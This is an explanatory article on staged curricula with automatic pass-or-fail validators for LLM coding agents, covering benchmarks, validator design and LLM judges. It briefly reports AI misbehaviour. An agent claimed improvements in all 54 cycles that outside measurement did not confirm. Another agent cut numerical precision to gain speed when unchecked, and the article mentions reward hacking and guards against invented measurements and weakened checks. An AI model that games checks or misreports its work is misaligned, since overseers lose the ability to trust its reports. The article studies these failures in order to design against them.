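# Staged curricula for LLM agents with automatic pass-or-fail validators

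## What a staged curriculum with automatic validators is

A staged curriculum with automatic validators is a method for getting an AI system to build or learn something in steps. The system attempts one part of the work and moves on to the next only after a program, rather than a person, has checked the result and accepted it. The method suits software best because a computer can run code and compare the result with what should have happened. Developers use it to train AI models and to steer models that are already trained.

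### The parts

An LLM agent does the work. It is a large language model (LLM) that acts in repeated steps instead of answering once. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model that inspects a repository (a project's folder of source files), edits files, and runs build and test commands. The model can do this only inside a surrounding program, the harness, which supplies the loop, the tools and the instructions.

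The environment is the software in which the agent works: the task text, the files, the tools, and the program that scores the result. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state after an action, a reward, and an observation function that determines what the agent sees. A coding agent sees only what its own commands print, not the whole state of the machine, and it chooses each action from the history of that output. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI laboratories and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found that the field has no settled distinction between an "environment" and a "task".

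A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first reading it to the final state of the files. A validator is a program that examines the output *y* of a rollout and returns *v(y)* = 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. In a survey of reasoning in LLM agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) list unit tests (small programs that each check one behaviour), constraint checkers and simulators as examples. The pass rate is the average of *v* over several rollouts, so six passes in eight attempts give a pass rate of 0.75. A gate is the rule for deciding from these results whether to advance the agent or hold it back. For example, a gate might require a single pass or a pass rate of at least 0.9.

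### An example in four stages

In this made-up example, an agent has to build a key-value store, a small database that keeps values under names. If a user stores "blue" under "colour", a later request for "colour" returns "blue". The curriculum divides the work like this.

| Stage | What the agent adds | What the validator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory | Store and read values while the program runs | Writes values, overwrites some, reads all of them back |
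| 2. Disk | Save the values to disk | Stops the program normally, restarts it, reads again |
| 3. Crash recovery | Recover after a sudden stop | Kills the program in the middle of a write, restarts it, looks for lost or damaged values |
| 4. Several clients | Serve several clients at once | Runs many clients in parallel and compares their results |

Suppose the agent has passed stage 1. The environment releases stage 2 by copying the new instructions and materials into the agent's working folder, and keeps stages 3 and 4 hidden. The agent edits the code, runs it, reads the output, and declares the work finished. The validator then starts the store, writes a few hundred values, restarts it, and tries to read the values back. The agent's code held the last dozen values in a buffer and never wrote them out, so the check fails and the agent can't move on to stage 3.

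Systems differ in what they do after a failed check. In the simplest kind, which Liu and colleagues describe, the agent starts from scratch each time until an attempt passes. They call this feedback non-diagnostic because it rejects an output without explaining the fault. Other systems return a reason. The gate in *ForgeTrain* reports whether a candidate fell short on quality or speed, along with the measured values. In the store example, a useful message would be that the last twelve keys were missing after the restart. The agent then fixes the buffer, the check passes, and the accepted code becomes the starting point for stage 3. If the agent had made things worse, a system like the one He and colleagues built would have rolled back the whole change.

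### Origins

Ordering training material from easy to hard long predates LLM agents. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named the idea for machine learning in *Curriculum Learning*, and traced it to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on networks that learn grammar and to the "shaping" that animal trainers practise. They defined a curriculum as a reweighting of the target distribution of examples *P(z)* into *Q*<sub>λ</sub>*(z)* ∝ *W*<sub>λ</sub>*(z)P(z)*. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the examples grow more varied and no weight ever falls, until all the weights are equal. In one experiment, a small neural network learned to sort pictures of shapes, first squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. Across 20 random starts, it did best when half of the allowed training time went to the easy shapes, and a network that trained on both sets together did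 worse. The switch to the harder shapes came at a preset time and did not depend on passing a test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to LLM agents in *Voyager*, a system that used GPT-4, with its weights fixed, to play Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 proposed each new task based on what the agent owned and its past failures, and the system saved working programs in a library for reuse. The number of different items the agent found fell by 93% when a random order replaced the curriculum, and by 73% without the check on success. That check was another GPT-4 prompt, not a validator in the sense used here, and it sometimes missed a success. The agent also did not have to pass a task to move on, because the system asked for a different one after four failed rounds.

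### Two kinds of staging

"Staging" covers two arrangements that behave differently. In the key-value store, every stage adds to the same program, so code from stage 1 is still running in stage 4, along with any weakness that the stage 1 validator missed. *ForgeTrain* uses this arrangement on a full-sized project. The agent starts from an empty repository and builds software for training language models through milestones that each end in a gate. It must reproduce the results of a trusted existing program bit for bit before it may depart from that program to gain speed. No person took part once the loop had started. He and colleagues report seven finished engines, each of which used its hardware's computing capacity 4.7–33.2% better than the reference program did.

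The other arrangement is a set of separate tasks in order of difficulty. An agent might write single functions first, then small tools, then whole databases, starting each task in a fresh folder. Li and colleagues describe environments like this, in which the tasks grow harder as the agent improves. No code has to pass from one task to the next, so anything that carries over must be stored in the agent itself. If the model's weights stay fixed and it keeps no notes, the order of the tasks makes no difference, because the agent approaches the fiftieth task just as it would have if that task had come first. *Voyager* combines the two arrangements, since its tasks are separate but its library carries code forward.

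### What can improve

A report that an agent "got through the curriculum" can therefore mean three things. One is that the model's weights changed, which is training in the strict sense. *AuraForge* (2026) did this kind of training, though not in stages. It trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on coding tasks with automatic tests for function and security. The share of tasks the model solved on the first attempt rose by 19.7 percentage points on the functional tests and 6.2 points on the security tests.

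The weights may also stay fixed while the agent's stored notes or skills grow, as in *Voyager*. In *ForgeTrain*, only the program under construction improves, and the same model starts and finishes the engine. A system can combine these routes. *ForgeSystem* (2026), a later system that includes *ForgeTrain*, feeds its production records back through finished artefacts, changes to the harness, and model training.

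One way to tell them apart is to give the agent a new task in an empty folder. Better weights can help with it, and so can a skill library if someone copies it across, but a key-value store the agent has already built won't.

### Programs in place of human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to train a language model by reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a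 verification function. A correct answer receives a fixed reward α, and any other answer receives 0. In most of the *Tulu 3* tasks, such as mathematics problems, the model answers once. With an agent, the validator scores the whole rollout, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards the behaviour that passed, often by comparing several rollouts of the same task.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and staged curricula are separate ideas. A developer can run RLVR on tasks in random order, and can also require a model to pass one stage before starting the next without ever training it. Both use a program instead of a human judge, and the usual argument for doing so is that a program is cheaper, faster and more repeatable.

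*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits RLVR with eliminating the expense of collecting preference data, but good checks still cost money. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single training task at $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. Validators save money because the developer pays for each one once and can run it on every rollout. Speed is probably a stronger argument for them than cost. *AuraForge* notes that in ordinary software work, agents increasingly produce more code than people can review. Training multiplies the load, since the same interviewees mention 64 or 128 rollouts on one task, too many for people to read.

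*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) includes repeatability in its definition, requiring the mechanism behind the reward to be deterministic and reproducible. Human ratings often don't meet that requirement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But harm is a question of values, and two engineers would presumably agree more readily on whether a database had lost a record, so the figure is weak evidence of how badly people would grade code.

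There is good evidence against letting an agent judge its own work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested an agent that made repeated changes meant to raise conversion, the share of visitors who do what a site wants of them. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, while outside measurement found no gain or a loss in 56% of them. A gate that relied on the agent's own claims accepted all 18 cycles it was given. The study is weaker evidence for any particular validator, since a gate that accepts only measured gains rejects losses by definition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends using execution results to decide whether work moves on, but acknowledges that neither of the two sources it cites for the practice gives a controlled estimate of its effect.

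This approach is limited because a validator tests only the properties someone wrote a check for. A key-value store could pass all four stages and still leave its data file open to every user of the machine, because no check in the table covers file permissions. *AuraForge* exists because most training resources for coding agents draw on functional tests, which leave out security. One researcher told Barber and Denain that unit tests cannot distinguish between the many solutions that may pass them, even when some are plainly better engineering. An agent may also pass in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which is known as reward hacking.

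Human judges also have a blind spot. *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a small study, had an agent write scripts for Blender, a 3D graphics program. Each script was to produce a scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. One human evaluator saw only the rendered picture, never the code, and commented on four points: whether every object was there, whether each stood on the ground, whether any overlapped, and whether the sizes were plausible. The agent used a Claude model whose weights stayed fixed; only its library of approved functions could grow. Three groups received increasingly detailed instructions and made ten runs each. All 30 runs failed on overlap, so none satisfied all four points.

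The clearest failure came in the group with the most detailed instructions, which called for collision checks against all objects in the scene. The agent's code counted the ground as one of those objects, so every tree registered as colliding with the ground it stood on. The placement routine ran out of time, and the picture came out with trees or cars missing. When the evaluator reported this, the agent rewrote the placement code but left the house out of the checks, so things overlapped. When the evaluator reported the overlap, the agent put every object back into the checks, and the original fault returned. The evaluator described each fault accurately but could not identify the cause. A fourth group received one extra line of instructions, to leave the ground out of collision checks, and reached a correct scene within three cycles in three separate tests.

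The study is small, covering one kind of task, one evaluator and one model family. The comparison is also uneven, because the failing groups stopped after two cycles and the successful one had up to three. The extra line gave the agent the answer, so the result shows that the missing information mattered, but Wang and Wang did not test whether an automatic validator would have supplied it. A program that checked only the finished picture and returned "fail" would have given the agent even less information than the evaluator did. They suggest exposing signals from inside the run, such as timeouts and repeated collisions, but a validator can report those only if its author chose to record them.

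## Dividing a task into stages

A validator can only check what its stage contains, so developers need to divide the task first. They can split a project into components, follow the order in which users would request features, or start with single-rule tasks and combine more rules later. Some curricula instead order stages by how strict the check is or how many steps a task takes. The division determines what the agent can see at each stage and how far an early mistake can spread.

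### Components and milestones

The simplest way to divide a task is by the parts of the product. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an agent with fixed weights that writes C programs from a checklist of features. The checklist and tests exist before coding starts, and the agent implements one item at a time. It gives independent items to fresh subagents, which are separate runs that each receive only the instructions, the code and one item. Each subagent therefore handles one behaviour, and several can work at once. The plan must correctly identify which items are independent, because if two items both change how the program stores its data, the subagents could make edits that work separately but clash when combined.

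*ForgeTrain*, the system that builds software for training language models, uses a more elaborate version. Its milestones are intermediate targets that can be checked against the trusted reference program. A person supplies a script that runs the reference and a file that describes the target model and hardware. The agent runs the reference once, records the results, and writes the milestones and gate scripts itself. It keeps splitting a distant goal until each step is short enough to finish and to check against the reference. The milestones depend on the job. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one milestone is to split the model's calculations across processors. A model with 0.5 billion parameters doesn't need that, so it has a milestone for dividing the training data among processors instead.

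The harness then freezes the scripts, after which the agent can edit only the program it is building. It can't change the gate conditions, the size of the test runs, the recorded results of the reference, the training data, the build process or the outside software packages. A second agent reviews each change for invented measurements and weakened checks. There is little point in keeping the later milestones secret, because the first agent drew up the list, but it can't change them. The harness gives it the current target, the measurements from the last attempt, and notes on which optimisations have helped before.

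In the first phase, the gates compare every recorded value, such as the gradients that drive the model's learning, bit for bit with the reference's. An engine that passed this phase ran at about 80% of the reference's speed. In the second phase, each gate starts a real training run and measures throughput (data processed per second) and training quality, which must match the reference's.

The smallest gain among the seven engines was on a model with 1 billion parameters, where use of the hardware's capacity rose from 48.5% to 50.8%. The largest was on a model with 130 million parameters, where it rose from 23.0% to 30.6%. The engines overtook their references after roughly 12 to 20 rounds on Nvidia's H100 processors and 3 to 5 on Huawei's Ascend 910. He and colleagues also ran longer training with three of the engines, and the models' average benchmark scores stayed within one point of those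 of models trained with the references.

He et al. did not measure how much the milestones alone contributed. They ran two comparisons, each on a single model, and neither removed only the milestones. Without the harness, the agent gained speed by lowering the numerical precision of part of the training, so the run gave no verified improvement at equal quality. With the milestones but without the quality criterion, the agent stayed near 37% of capacity for 33 rounds, against 46.1% for the full system, because it kept treating exact agreement with the reference as a requirement. This suggests that milestones need a clear criterion for passing. The method also relied on a finished program to compare against, which most projects lack.

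### Successive requests on the same code

A developer can instead divide the task so that each stage adds something a user can see. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the histories of real software projects to build a benchmark of tasks divided this way. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and then support for files as input. The 73 tasks have 2 to 10 stages each, 3.6 on average. The benchmark tests existing models without training them.

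Each stage gives the agent a description of the required behaviour and an interface contract, which lists the exact names, inputs and error messages that the tests rely on. The agent cannot access the hidden tests, the reference solution or any later requests. At the end of each stage, a gate runs one set of tests for the new behaviour and another for behaviour that existed before, and records the result without showing it to the agent. The next stage starts from the code the agent left, even if it is broken. A last gate tests the complete feature on the final code.

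Wang and colleagues place this on a scale of four levels of help. A user may explain how to fix a failed stage, point out the faulty behaviour, say only whether the stage passed, or say nothing. *FeatureArc* tests the last level. A curriculum that holds the agent back with a bare "fail" corresponds to the third. These are the scores for ten agents together:

| What the tests covered | Pass rate |
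|---|---|
| First stage | 62.7% |
| A later stage, when all earlier stages had passed | 70.1% |
| New behaviour only, when the previous stage had passed | 70.2% |
| New behaviour only, when the previous stage had failed | 22.6% |
| Whole feature, all tasks | 28.5% |
| Whole feature, two-stage tasks | 44.4% |
| Whole feature, tasks of five or more stages | 1.5% |

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of the features. Later stages don't seem to be harder in themselves. Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, the pass rate ranged from 66.6% to 77.7% from the second stage on, with no downward trend. Agents do worse at later stages because they carry earlier failures forward. Part of the gap between 70.2% and 22.6% must reflect easier tasks, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same task, and the gap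 was still large (72.6% against 29.0%). That comparison doesn't rule out differences in ability, since a stronger agent is more likely to have passed the previous stage.

The run records, which language models labelled and one researcher checked by hand in a sample, support the same explanation. Of the later stages that failed, 72.9% involved a defect from an earlier stage. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. A gate that stopped the agent and reported the failure could therefore catch many errors that agents miss, but *FeatureArc* has no such gate, so its results don't show how many agents would recover after a report.

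Of 273 runs that passed the last stage's gate, 69 failed the final test of the whole feature. Testing only the newest addition would have missed these failures.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses the same arrangement with much larger stages. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, with a time limit of two to four hours per step. The material released at each step depends on the kind of work. An agent speeding up a library receives a list of functions and a guide to timing them, while one upgrading a programming language from version to version receives the next version's specification and usually some sample tests. In most tasks, the validators' own tests stay hidden. The best model, again Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model.

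Successive requests suit a product whose users will want changes, and they leave a working program at the end of each stage. They also create work for whoever maintains the validators, because a new request can make an old test wrong. Lua 5.3, for example, introduced a separate integer type, which changes some numerical results. An agent that followed the new specification would fail a test that still expected the old results. Zeng and colleagues let a step change earlier behaviour only where that step's specification changes it, and the validator then expects the new result.

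### The number of rules in a task

A customer-service agent handles separate requests under a company's rules instead of building a product, and a request becomes harder as more of those rules apply to it. GRADUS (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates graded tasks of this kind from an existing environment's policies, tools and database structure, without needing example tasks.

A language model first turns this material into "guarded operators". Each operator lists what follows from an action *a* under different conditions:

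*g(a)* = { *r*<sub>1</sub> ⇒ *q*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> ⇒ *q*<sub>2</sub>, … }

Here *r* is a condition and *q* is its consequence. If the action is cancelling a flight, one pair might link an eligible booking to a refund, and another might link an ineligible booking to a refusal. GRADUS then writes outlines of tasks that exercise one operator and extends them over several generations. An extension can change a booking and then cancel it under the rules that apply after the change, add an unrelated request, or repeat an action for several items. The system records which rules and outcomes the tasks already cover and directs new tasks towards those they don't. It may also reword the customer's request to make it vague or insistent without changing what the agent has to do.

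GRADUS then turns each outline into a concrete task with a proposed solution. A simulated customer talks to a solving agent, and a program replays the proposed solution and the agent's actions from the same starting database. It accepts the task if both replays end in the same state and the policy checks pass. Otherwise, a language model looks for the fault, and GRADUS repairs the task or searches for a better solution. Discarding the failures would have lost many of the harder tasks. Medium and hard tasks made up 41% of those that passed at the first attempt, but 75% of those recovered in the second round and 83% in the third.

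The difficulty grading appears to work, since the success rate of a model that had not trained on the tasks fell steadily from 0.87 on the shallowest to 0.17 on the deepest, five levels down. The agent has the same tools and policies at every level, and only the request grows more complicated. The agent does not see the task's full description or the proposed solution.

Ping and colleagues then trained models on these tasks, mainly by imitation of accepted solutions for levels 1 to 3 and mainly by reinforcement learning for levels 4 and 5. The models did not have to reach a set pass rate before starting the harder levels. A model with 30 billion parameters rose from 59% to 89% on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The 89% result depended on both reinforcement learning and training tasks generated by Claude Opus 4.5. Imitation alone brought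 the model to about 84%, or 76% when a weaker open model, Qwen3-235B, generated the tasks.

It is uncertain how much of this came from combining rules. With Qwen3-235B as the generator and training by imitation alone, removing the extension step lowered success on ambiguous requests to an in-car assistant from 60% to 55%, but each figure varied by about five points between runs. Removing the guarded operators lowered success by 15 points. None of these tests changed the order of training, so they don't show whether easy tasks should come first.

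A stage can also release new actions. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, trained Qwen3-32B to write code with 12 little-known software development kits (SDKs). Tasks in the first phase need a single SDK call, tasks in the second need a chain of two to four calls, and tasks in the third are whole programs. The system reads the SDK's source code to find which calls can follow one another, based on whether one returns a type that the next accepts. After each phase, it certifies the patterns that the model has used successfully often enough, with thresholds of 0.7 for success and five for the number of different tasks.

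Each certified pattern becomes a single new entry in the model's vocabulary for the next stage, and patterns the model hasn't mastered stay unavailable. When the model chooses a pattern, the system blocks any text that doesn't lead towards the pattern's next function, but the model still picks names and values. The model can also write the code piece by piece as before, without the patterns.

The model trained with both stages and patterns solved 61.4% of the tasks. The same training algorithm reached 55.4% with stages alone and 52.7% with neither, which was the baseline. The 2.7-point gain from stages is hard to interpret because the baseline also lacked the extra rewards for good code that the other two versions received. The six-point gain from patterns comes from a fairer comparison because both versions received the same rewards. Kadam also tested the models on 132 tasks from the libraries'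 own tutorials, where the full method led the baseline by 8.2 points. The approach needs a library whose calls fit together. On MCP Python, where few calls do, the lead shrank to 0.7 points.

### Who writes the stages

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) wrote the 196 stages of the 36 problems in *SlopCodeBench* by hand, and at least one other author reviewed each problem. They dropped problems that didn't test design decisions and those that a leading agent could solve in one go. Writing by hand gives the author control over what each stage tests, but it takes time, and the stages reflect one person's guess about how software grows.

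A model can write stages faster. *ForgeTrain*, GRADUS and *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) all use one for this. In the last of these, a model invents a software project and divides it into at most five phases, then modules, then tasks about the size of one pull request (a change that a colleague could review in one sitting). A second agent writes the tests for one task, then waits for the coding agent to complete it before writing tests for the next, so that the tests fit the existing code. Changing the prompt is often enough to cover a new field.

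A model can write a faulty stage as easily as a faulty program. Zhu and colleagues generated tests so strict that they let the coding agent see them, after having it write its own checks. Execution catches some bad stages but misses others. Two people inspected the hardest tasks that GRADUS generated, all of which had passed its automatic checks, and judged 87.5% of the airline tasks, 100% of the shop tasks and 90.5% of the in-car tasks correct.

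Mining a project's history avoids guesswork about the order of stages, because developers added the features in that sequence. The *FeatureArc* pipeline traces the changes that belong to one feature, removes them all from the finished code to get the starting point, and puts them back one stage at a time. It keeps a test for new behaviour only if the test fails before the stage and passes after it. The process also yields a reference solution for every stage. The history does not supply written instructions, so in *FeatureArc* a language model writes them. Checking the tasks also takes considerable work. From 100 candidates, *FeatureArc* excluded seven for defects, most of them because the tests required behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, and the final set after a manual check had 73 tasks. Models may also have seen public code of this kind during training.

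*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a mixture of these methods. Each task starts from at least two public issues (users' requests and bug reports) that suggest the same kind of change. One author writes the tests and another writes the reference solution, in separate workspaces, so the tests can't just copy the solution. Four coding models then attempt each task, and reviewers look for faults that the reference solution had not exposed. *SecProbe* (2026), a system that generates security tasks, uses file permissions to enforce a similar separation. Each step of its pipeline has its own permissions, and the step that writes the tests can't open the secure reference solution.

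Training requires many tasks, so models will probably have to write most of the stages. Trial runs with several different models are then a sensible precaution, because a single reference solution shows only that one way of meeting the instructions works.

### Common faults

The most obvious fault is a stage that is too large. If no attempt passes, the agent never advances and has no successes to learn from. More than a third of the runs in *FeatureArc* failed at the first stage. A reference solution proves that someone can pass the stage, but this agent may still be unable to. Reviewers of *Multi-step SWE* check that each step fits its time limit, and agents still fail most of the tasks. It makes sense to measure the pass rate in a few trial runs and split any stage that no run passes.

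Stages can also be too small. Changes that help only in combination belong in the same stage. When *ForgeTrain* rewrote one calculation, the first version took 5.19 milliseconds. The agent then made several such changes, and the time rose to between 6.3 and 6.9 milliseconds before a new data layout cut it to 2.22. Further work reduced it to 1.90. A gate that required an improvement after every edit would have rolled back the changes that made this speedup possible. He et al. address this problem through their notes on past optimisations, which encourage the agent to continue through a run of worse results.

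Another fault is a sequence whose stages don't build on one another. Before *FeatureArc*, the team at Tencent tried splitting single feature requests into stages and found that the pieces behaved largely like independent tasks. In the mined version, a later stage shares on average 54.3% of its changed files with earlier ones. Independent tasks can still train a model, as those in GRADUS do. But in a project where all the stages add to one program, a gate between unrelated stages delays the agent without protecting later work. A developer can test for this by giving the agent a late stage without the code from the stage before. If the agent passes as often as it does with that code, the earlier stage contributed nothing to the later one.

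The last fault, which is harder to see in advance, is that an agent can pass an early stage with a shortcut that forces it to rewrite the code later. *SlopCodeBench* is about this problem. In one of its tasks, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that hard-codes Python's rules into the search will pass the first stage but have to rewrite its code at the second and fifth. The instructions describe only the tool's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design. At each new stage, it sees its own code but not its earlier conversation.

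Orlanski and colleagues measure the decay of the code with a score called erosion. They first give each function *f* a weight:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion, the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, rose in 77% of the runs. In one solution to the search task, a function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth stage. Asking the agent for cleaner code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline.

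No agent completed any of the 36 problems. GPT 5.5, the best of 15 models, passed 14.8% of the stages when the tests included all earlier requirements, and 28.1% when only the new ones counted. So in about half of the stages where its additions worked, something older failed. These results don't prove that poor structure caused the failures, because Orlanski and colleagues did not give agents a well-designed early version for comparison. The *FeatureArc* results suggest that ordinary bugs from earlier stages account for a good part of such failures. Rerunning the old tests catches those bugs, but it can't detect a design that works now and will be hard to extend.

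### The key-value store

The four-stage key-value store from the earlier example divides by successive requests. A developer could release and withhold the following:

| Stage | Released when the stage opens | Withheld from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory | Commands for storing and reading, with exact replies and error messages; an empty folder; a compiler; a few sample tests | The validator's values and the order in which it writes them; permission for the store to write files; stages 2–4 |
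| 2. Disk | The accepted code from stage 1; a data folder; the rule that a normal stop must lose nothing; a script that restarts the store | How much the validator writes before it stops the store; stages 3 and 4 |
| 3. Crash recovery | The accepted code from stage 2; the rule that every confirmed write must survive a sudden stop; a practice script that kills the store | The moments at which the validator kills the store; stage 4 |
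| 4. Several clients | The accepted code from stage 3; the rule for two writes to the same name at once; permission to accept network connections; a sample program with two clients | The number of clients in the validator and the timing of their requests |

At every stage, the agent may edit the store's code and write its own tests. The validator runs in a separate, sealed-off container on a copy of the agent's folder. Zeng and colleagues do the same, which keeps the hidden tests off the machine where the agent works. The validator also repeats the checks from all earlier stages. The commands stay the same throughout, so a correct store doesn't fail because of how the agent organised its code.

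This division allows a shortcut at stage 2, where the easiest way to save the values is to write them all to one file when the store shuts down. That passes because the validator stops the program normally. It fails at stage 3, where a sudden stop leaves an old file or none at all, and the agent has to replace its whole storage method. A sentence at stage 2 warning that a later version must survive a crash might prevent this. A developer who wants a working store should include that sentence, unless the goal is to measure the agent's foresight.

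The developer could also move the boundary between stages. One task in *Multi-step SWE* follows the real history of the database engine turso, and its first step already includes a write-ahead log, where the database records each change before making it so that it can recover after a crash. Merging stages 2 and 3 would do something similar for the key-value store. The agent would throw away less code, but a weak agent might never pass the larger stage.

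## Choosing and writing the validators

A pass shows only that the program met the conditions the validator checked. In the third stage of the key-value store, a validator could check that the code compiles, that it still answers ordinary requests, or that a confirmed write is still there after a power failure. Most stages need several checks. It makes sense to run the quick ones first, so that a broken program fails before it reaches the slow ones.

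### From format checks to proofs

The weakest validators check only the form of the output. A schema lists the fields the data must contain and their types, and a program can check an answer against it in milliseconds. A pass means that the next program can read the output, but the content may still be wrong. A format check can still change how a model behaves. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trained the weights of small models to use software tools, ended a rollout with a reward of −1 at the first malformed tool call. This saved computing time, but it also penalized an agent for declining to use a tool. On tests of hallucination, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, and the paper names the format reward as the likely cause.

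Static checks examine code without running it. A parser confirms that the code follows the language's grammar, a type checker finds mistakes such as text where a number belongs, and a linter looks for suspicious patterns. *AgentLens* (2026), a system for evaluating coding agents, has a validator that fails if a code editor's analysis reports any error in the chosen files. These checks usually take seconds and cover lines that no test would reach. They don't show what the program does, so a key-value store that returns the wrong value for every key can pass them all.

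Compiling and running the code is the next step up. A pass shows that the program builds and completes one run without crashing or exceeding its limits. From here on, the developer also needs a sandbox, an isolated place where faulty code can do no harm. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) classified programs written by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, by how they ended. Averaged over six benchmarks, 22.5% failed to parse, crashed or ran out of time. Another 32.7% ran cleanly but gave a wrong answer, so a check that only ran the code would have missed more than half of the failures.

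Unit tests compare the program's behaviour with an expected result. As in *FeatureArc*, a stage needs tests of the new behaviour, which fail before the stage and pass after it, and tests of the old behaviour, which pass both times. Passing them shows only that the program handles the tested inputs. Each test takes little compute to run, but the number of old tests grows with each stage. All the tests should use only the program's public commands, so that a correct program with a different design can pass.

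A property test replaces the chosen inputs with random ones. The developer states a rule that must always hold, such as "a read returns the last value written", and a generator tries thousands of sequences to find one that breaks it. If a trusted reference program exists, the validator can feed both programs the same random inputs and compare the results. For the key-value store, an in-memory table written in a few lines of code is enough. Random testing tries far more cases than a handful of examples, but the generator may never produce the rare combination that fails, and the validator will treat a fault in the reference program as correct behaviour. The validator should record the random seed (the generator's starting number) so that a developer can repeat a failed run exactly.

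When a task leaves its result in files or a database rather than in a reply, the validator can inspect the final state, as GRADUS does for its customer-service tasks. This confirms that the change happened, whichever route the agent took. If the agent had to cancel a booking, a validator that checks only that booking will miss any others the agent cancelled by accident, so it is safer to compare the whole database before and after the task. The main difficulty is resetting the environment reliably to the same starting point.

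Speed limits and numerical tolerances are used to check whether a working program is good enough. A timing holds only for one machine and one workload, and it varies between runs, so a program near the limit may pass once and fail the next time. Repeating the runs on fixed hardware reduces this problem but takes several times the machine time. The gates in *ForgeTrain* had to start real training runs to measure throughput. Results can also vary in calculations with decimal fractions, because adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits, so someone has to decide how small a difference the validator should accept. These checks should come after the correctness tests, because incorrect code is often fast.

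The strongest evidence comes from formal methods. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes model checking, which tests properties on a simplified model with a limited number of states, from theorem proving, which derives them by logic. A proof can cover every input the specification allows, but the specification may be wrong. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order. A proof about crash recovery would also rest on assumptions about the disk. Checking a finished proof is often quick, but writing the specification and the proof takes much more work than writing tests. Researchers are applying reinforcement learning to this problem, as in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). For most stages, though, a proof would take more work than preventing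 the fault is worth.

### A language model as judge

Some requirements can't be checked with any of these methods. No simple program can decide whether an error message is clear or whether a design will be easy to extend. A second language model can judge the work automatically, but not deterministically. It generates words by sampling from probabilities, so it may give different verdicts on the same work. Always choosing the most likely word reduces the variation, but small numerical differences between runs can still change the verdict, and the provider may replace the model.

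A judge can also consistently pass agents that failed the task. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes how a judge may pass an agent that never reached the required page, because the agent's answer contained information that looked relevant.

Some evidence, however, favors combining code with a language-model judge. *Agent World Model* compared three sources of training reward: a GPT-5 judge that read the agent's actions, code that compared the database before and after, and the same judge given the code's results as well. The judge alone did worst and the combination did best. The paper attributes this to strict code failing agents for faults in the environment. A language model had generated the environments, and GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74 of 100 sampled. A judge may therefore help where the environment is unreliable. In a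 small, hand-built curriculum, the developer can repair the environment instead and use the judge for comments that don't affect whether the agent passes.

### Compiler feedback as a reward

A validator usually runs at the end of an attempt. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a way to score each step on the way there. A language server is the program that supplies a code editor with error messages, definitions and safe renaming. Zhang's system, RLCSF, records the server's output after each action and calculates a potential, a number for the state of the code:

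Φ(*B*<sub>t</sub>) = −*w*<sub>D</sub>*D*<sub>t</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub>*S*<sub>t</sub> + *w*<sub>A</sub>*A*<sub>t</sub>

*B*<sub>t</sub> is the record after step *t*, and *D*<sub>t</sub> is the number of errors and warnings in it. *S*<sub>t</sub> measures from 0 to 1 whether the next edit is safe to apply, and *A*<sub>t</sub> measures how confidently the system has found the piece of code that the agent means. The *w* terms are weights. The reward for the step is the change in potential, minus a penalty if the tool reported a failure (*E*<sub>t</sub> = 1):

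*r*<sub>t</sub> = γΦ(*B*<sub>t</sub>) − Φ(*B*<sub>t−1</sub>) − *w*<sub>E</sub>*E*<sub>t</sub>

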